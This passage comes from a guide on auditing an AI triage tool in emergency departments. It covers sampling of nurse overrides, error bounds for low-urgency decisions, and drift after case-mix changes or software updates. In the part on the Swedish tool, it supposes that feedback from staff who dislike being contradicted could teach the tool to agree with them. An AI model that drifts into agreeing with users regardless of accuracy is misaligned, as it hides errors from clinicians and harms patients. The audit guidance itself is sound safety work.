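Reviewers then score each decision without seeing the tool's suggestion or the nurse's rating. They use the same reference standard every time and check what happened to the patient over the next few days, phoning anyone who went home. They could also rescore 20 old cases in each round to see whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

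Suppose nurses accept 90% of suggestions and override 10%. A simple random sample of 400 decisions would contain only about 40 overrides, so the department instead picks 200 accepted and 200 overridden suggestions at random.

| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions | 90% | 10% |
| Nurses' mean confidence | 85% | 75% |
| Nurse's level correct | 80% | 55% |
| Tool's level correct | 80% | 30% |

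The overrides are worthwhile, since nurses are right in 55% of them and the tool would have been right in 30%. But the nurses' overconfidence gap is 20 points for overrides and only 5 points for accepted decisions. To get the nurses' overall accuracy, the department has to weight each column by how common that kind of decision is: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 55 = 77.5%. The tool alone would score 75%.

The table also shows that reviewing only disagreements would miss four out of five errors. Wrong suggestions that nurses accepted account for 18% of all decisions (0.9 × 20%), and wrong overrides account for 4.5%.

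The number of decisions a department can review depends on its staff. *Chapter 8. Evaluation and Quality Improvement*, from an older ESI handbook, recommends reviewing randomly chosen charts from different nurses, shifts and days of the week. It describes a common target, 10% of cases, as unrealistic in a busy department. One hospital in the chapter reviews 60 charts a month. At that rate, reviewing 400 decisions would take almost seven months.

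### Why confident, low-urgency decisions belong in the sample

Auditing only the decisions nurses were unsure about saves time but can miss most of the errors. Suppose nurses put 1,000 patients in levels 4 and 5. They are sure about 900 of them, of whom 9 turn out to be emergencies, and unsure about 100, of whom 3 do. The nurses' doubt is informative, because emergencies are three times as common among the patients they were unsure about. But an audit of those patients alone would find only 3 of the 12 missed emergencies. It also couldn't show whether confidence was informative, because it would include no confident decisions for comparison.

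These are the errors a department is least likely to hear about. A confident nurse has no reason to ask for a second opinion, and a low-urgency patient may wait a long time or go home before anyone else examines them. Starting a review from bad outcomes finds only some of these errors. An audit by healthdirect, an Australian telephone triage service, set out to examine callers who went to an emergency department although the triage hadn't directed them there. A service that examined only these callers would miss anyone who needed emergency care but stayed at home.

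Now suppose a department audits 300 randomly chosen low-urgency decisions and finds no missed emergency. The true rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, each decision would have a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 were clean would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

The audit therefore rules out error rates above about 1% by the usual 95% standard, but not lower ones. If the true rate were 0.5%, the department would find no errors in 22% of such audits. Dividing 3 by the number of clean decisions gives roughly the highest rate that an audit can't rule out. That limit is 5% after 60 clean decisions, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

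This assumes that the follow-up finds every emergency. If a third of them go unnoticed because the patients went to other hospitals or didn't answer the phone, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

Nurses in the three departments that Taylor and colleagues studied placed 32,300 patients in levels 4 and 5 in the 180 days after the tool arrived. A rate of 1% would mean 323 missed emergencies. Nobody has shown that the rate there was anywhere near that high, but the calculation shows why checking should continue after a clean audit of 300 decisions.

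### When accuracy moves and confidence doesn't

A tool can become less accurate without any change to its software. Suppose it is right for 90% of patients with a clear main complaint and 60% of older patients with vague symptoms. If these older patients make up 10% of arrivals, its overall accuracy is 87%. If a nearby clinic closes and their share rises to 30%, accuracy falls to 81%. The screen looks the same, and nurses seldom hear about the errors, so their confidence may not fall.

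A software update can do similar damage. With a 10% cut-off for level 2, the risk model in the earlier example caught 45 of 50 critically ill patients. If an update raises the cut-off to 15%, which only 38 of them reach, sensitivity drops from 90% to 76%. Nurses may even prefer the new version because it gives fewer false alarms.

The Swedish tool shows how hard it can be to notice such changes. A medical team constantly updates it with staff feedback, and one professional told Steerling and colleagues that it could learn as it got more input. Staff who assume that every update is an improvement may become more confident after one that makes the tool worse. If the feedback comes mostly from people who dislike being contradicted, the tool could also learn to agree with them, and the override rate would fall with no gain in accuracy.

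The ordinary audit would be slow to detect a fall like the one from 87% to 81%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two groups, it takes about 580 decisions before the change and 580 after it. A department therefore needs other signals that tell it when to test again. These thresholds are judgement calls, but they would be a reasonable start:

- The supplier changes the model, a cut-off or the wording of an explanation. Before switching over, the department can run both versions on the same 500 past patients and have reviewers examine everyone whose suggested level changed.
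- The hospital changes its record system, its triage guideline or the way staff enter vital signs.
- The mix of ages, main complaints or triage levels moves outside its range for the same month in earlier years.
- The override rate changes by more than a third, in either direction, and nobody can explain why.
- An audit or incident report reveals a missed emergency that both the nurse and the tool rated as low urgency.

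A change in the mix of triage levels can have several causes. In Ireland, the share of emergency patients in the second most urgent category rose from 10% to 22% over several years. The Irish health service's *National Quality Improvement Framework for Emergency Department Triage (2025–2027)* (HSE, 2025) attributes this to more complex patients, pressure on the system and updated triage guidance. When the guidance changes, the correct triage level changes for some patients, so reviewers should rescore some older cases under the new guidance before comparing accuracy across the two periods.

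A department should repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing triggers a new test. HSE recommends auditing triage twice a year. Its national audit of 2,245 cases found that nurses assigned the correct category in 81% and undertriaged 9%, so regular checks are worthwhile even without an AI tool.
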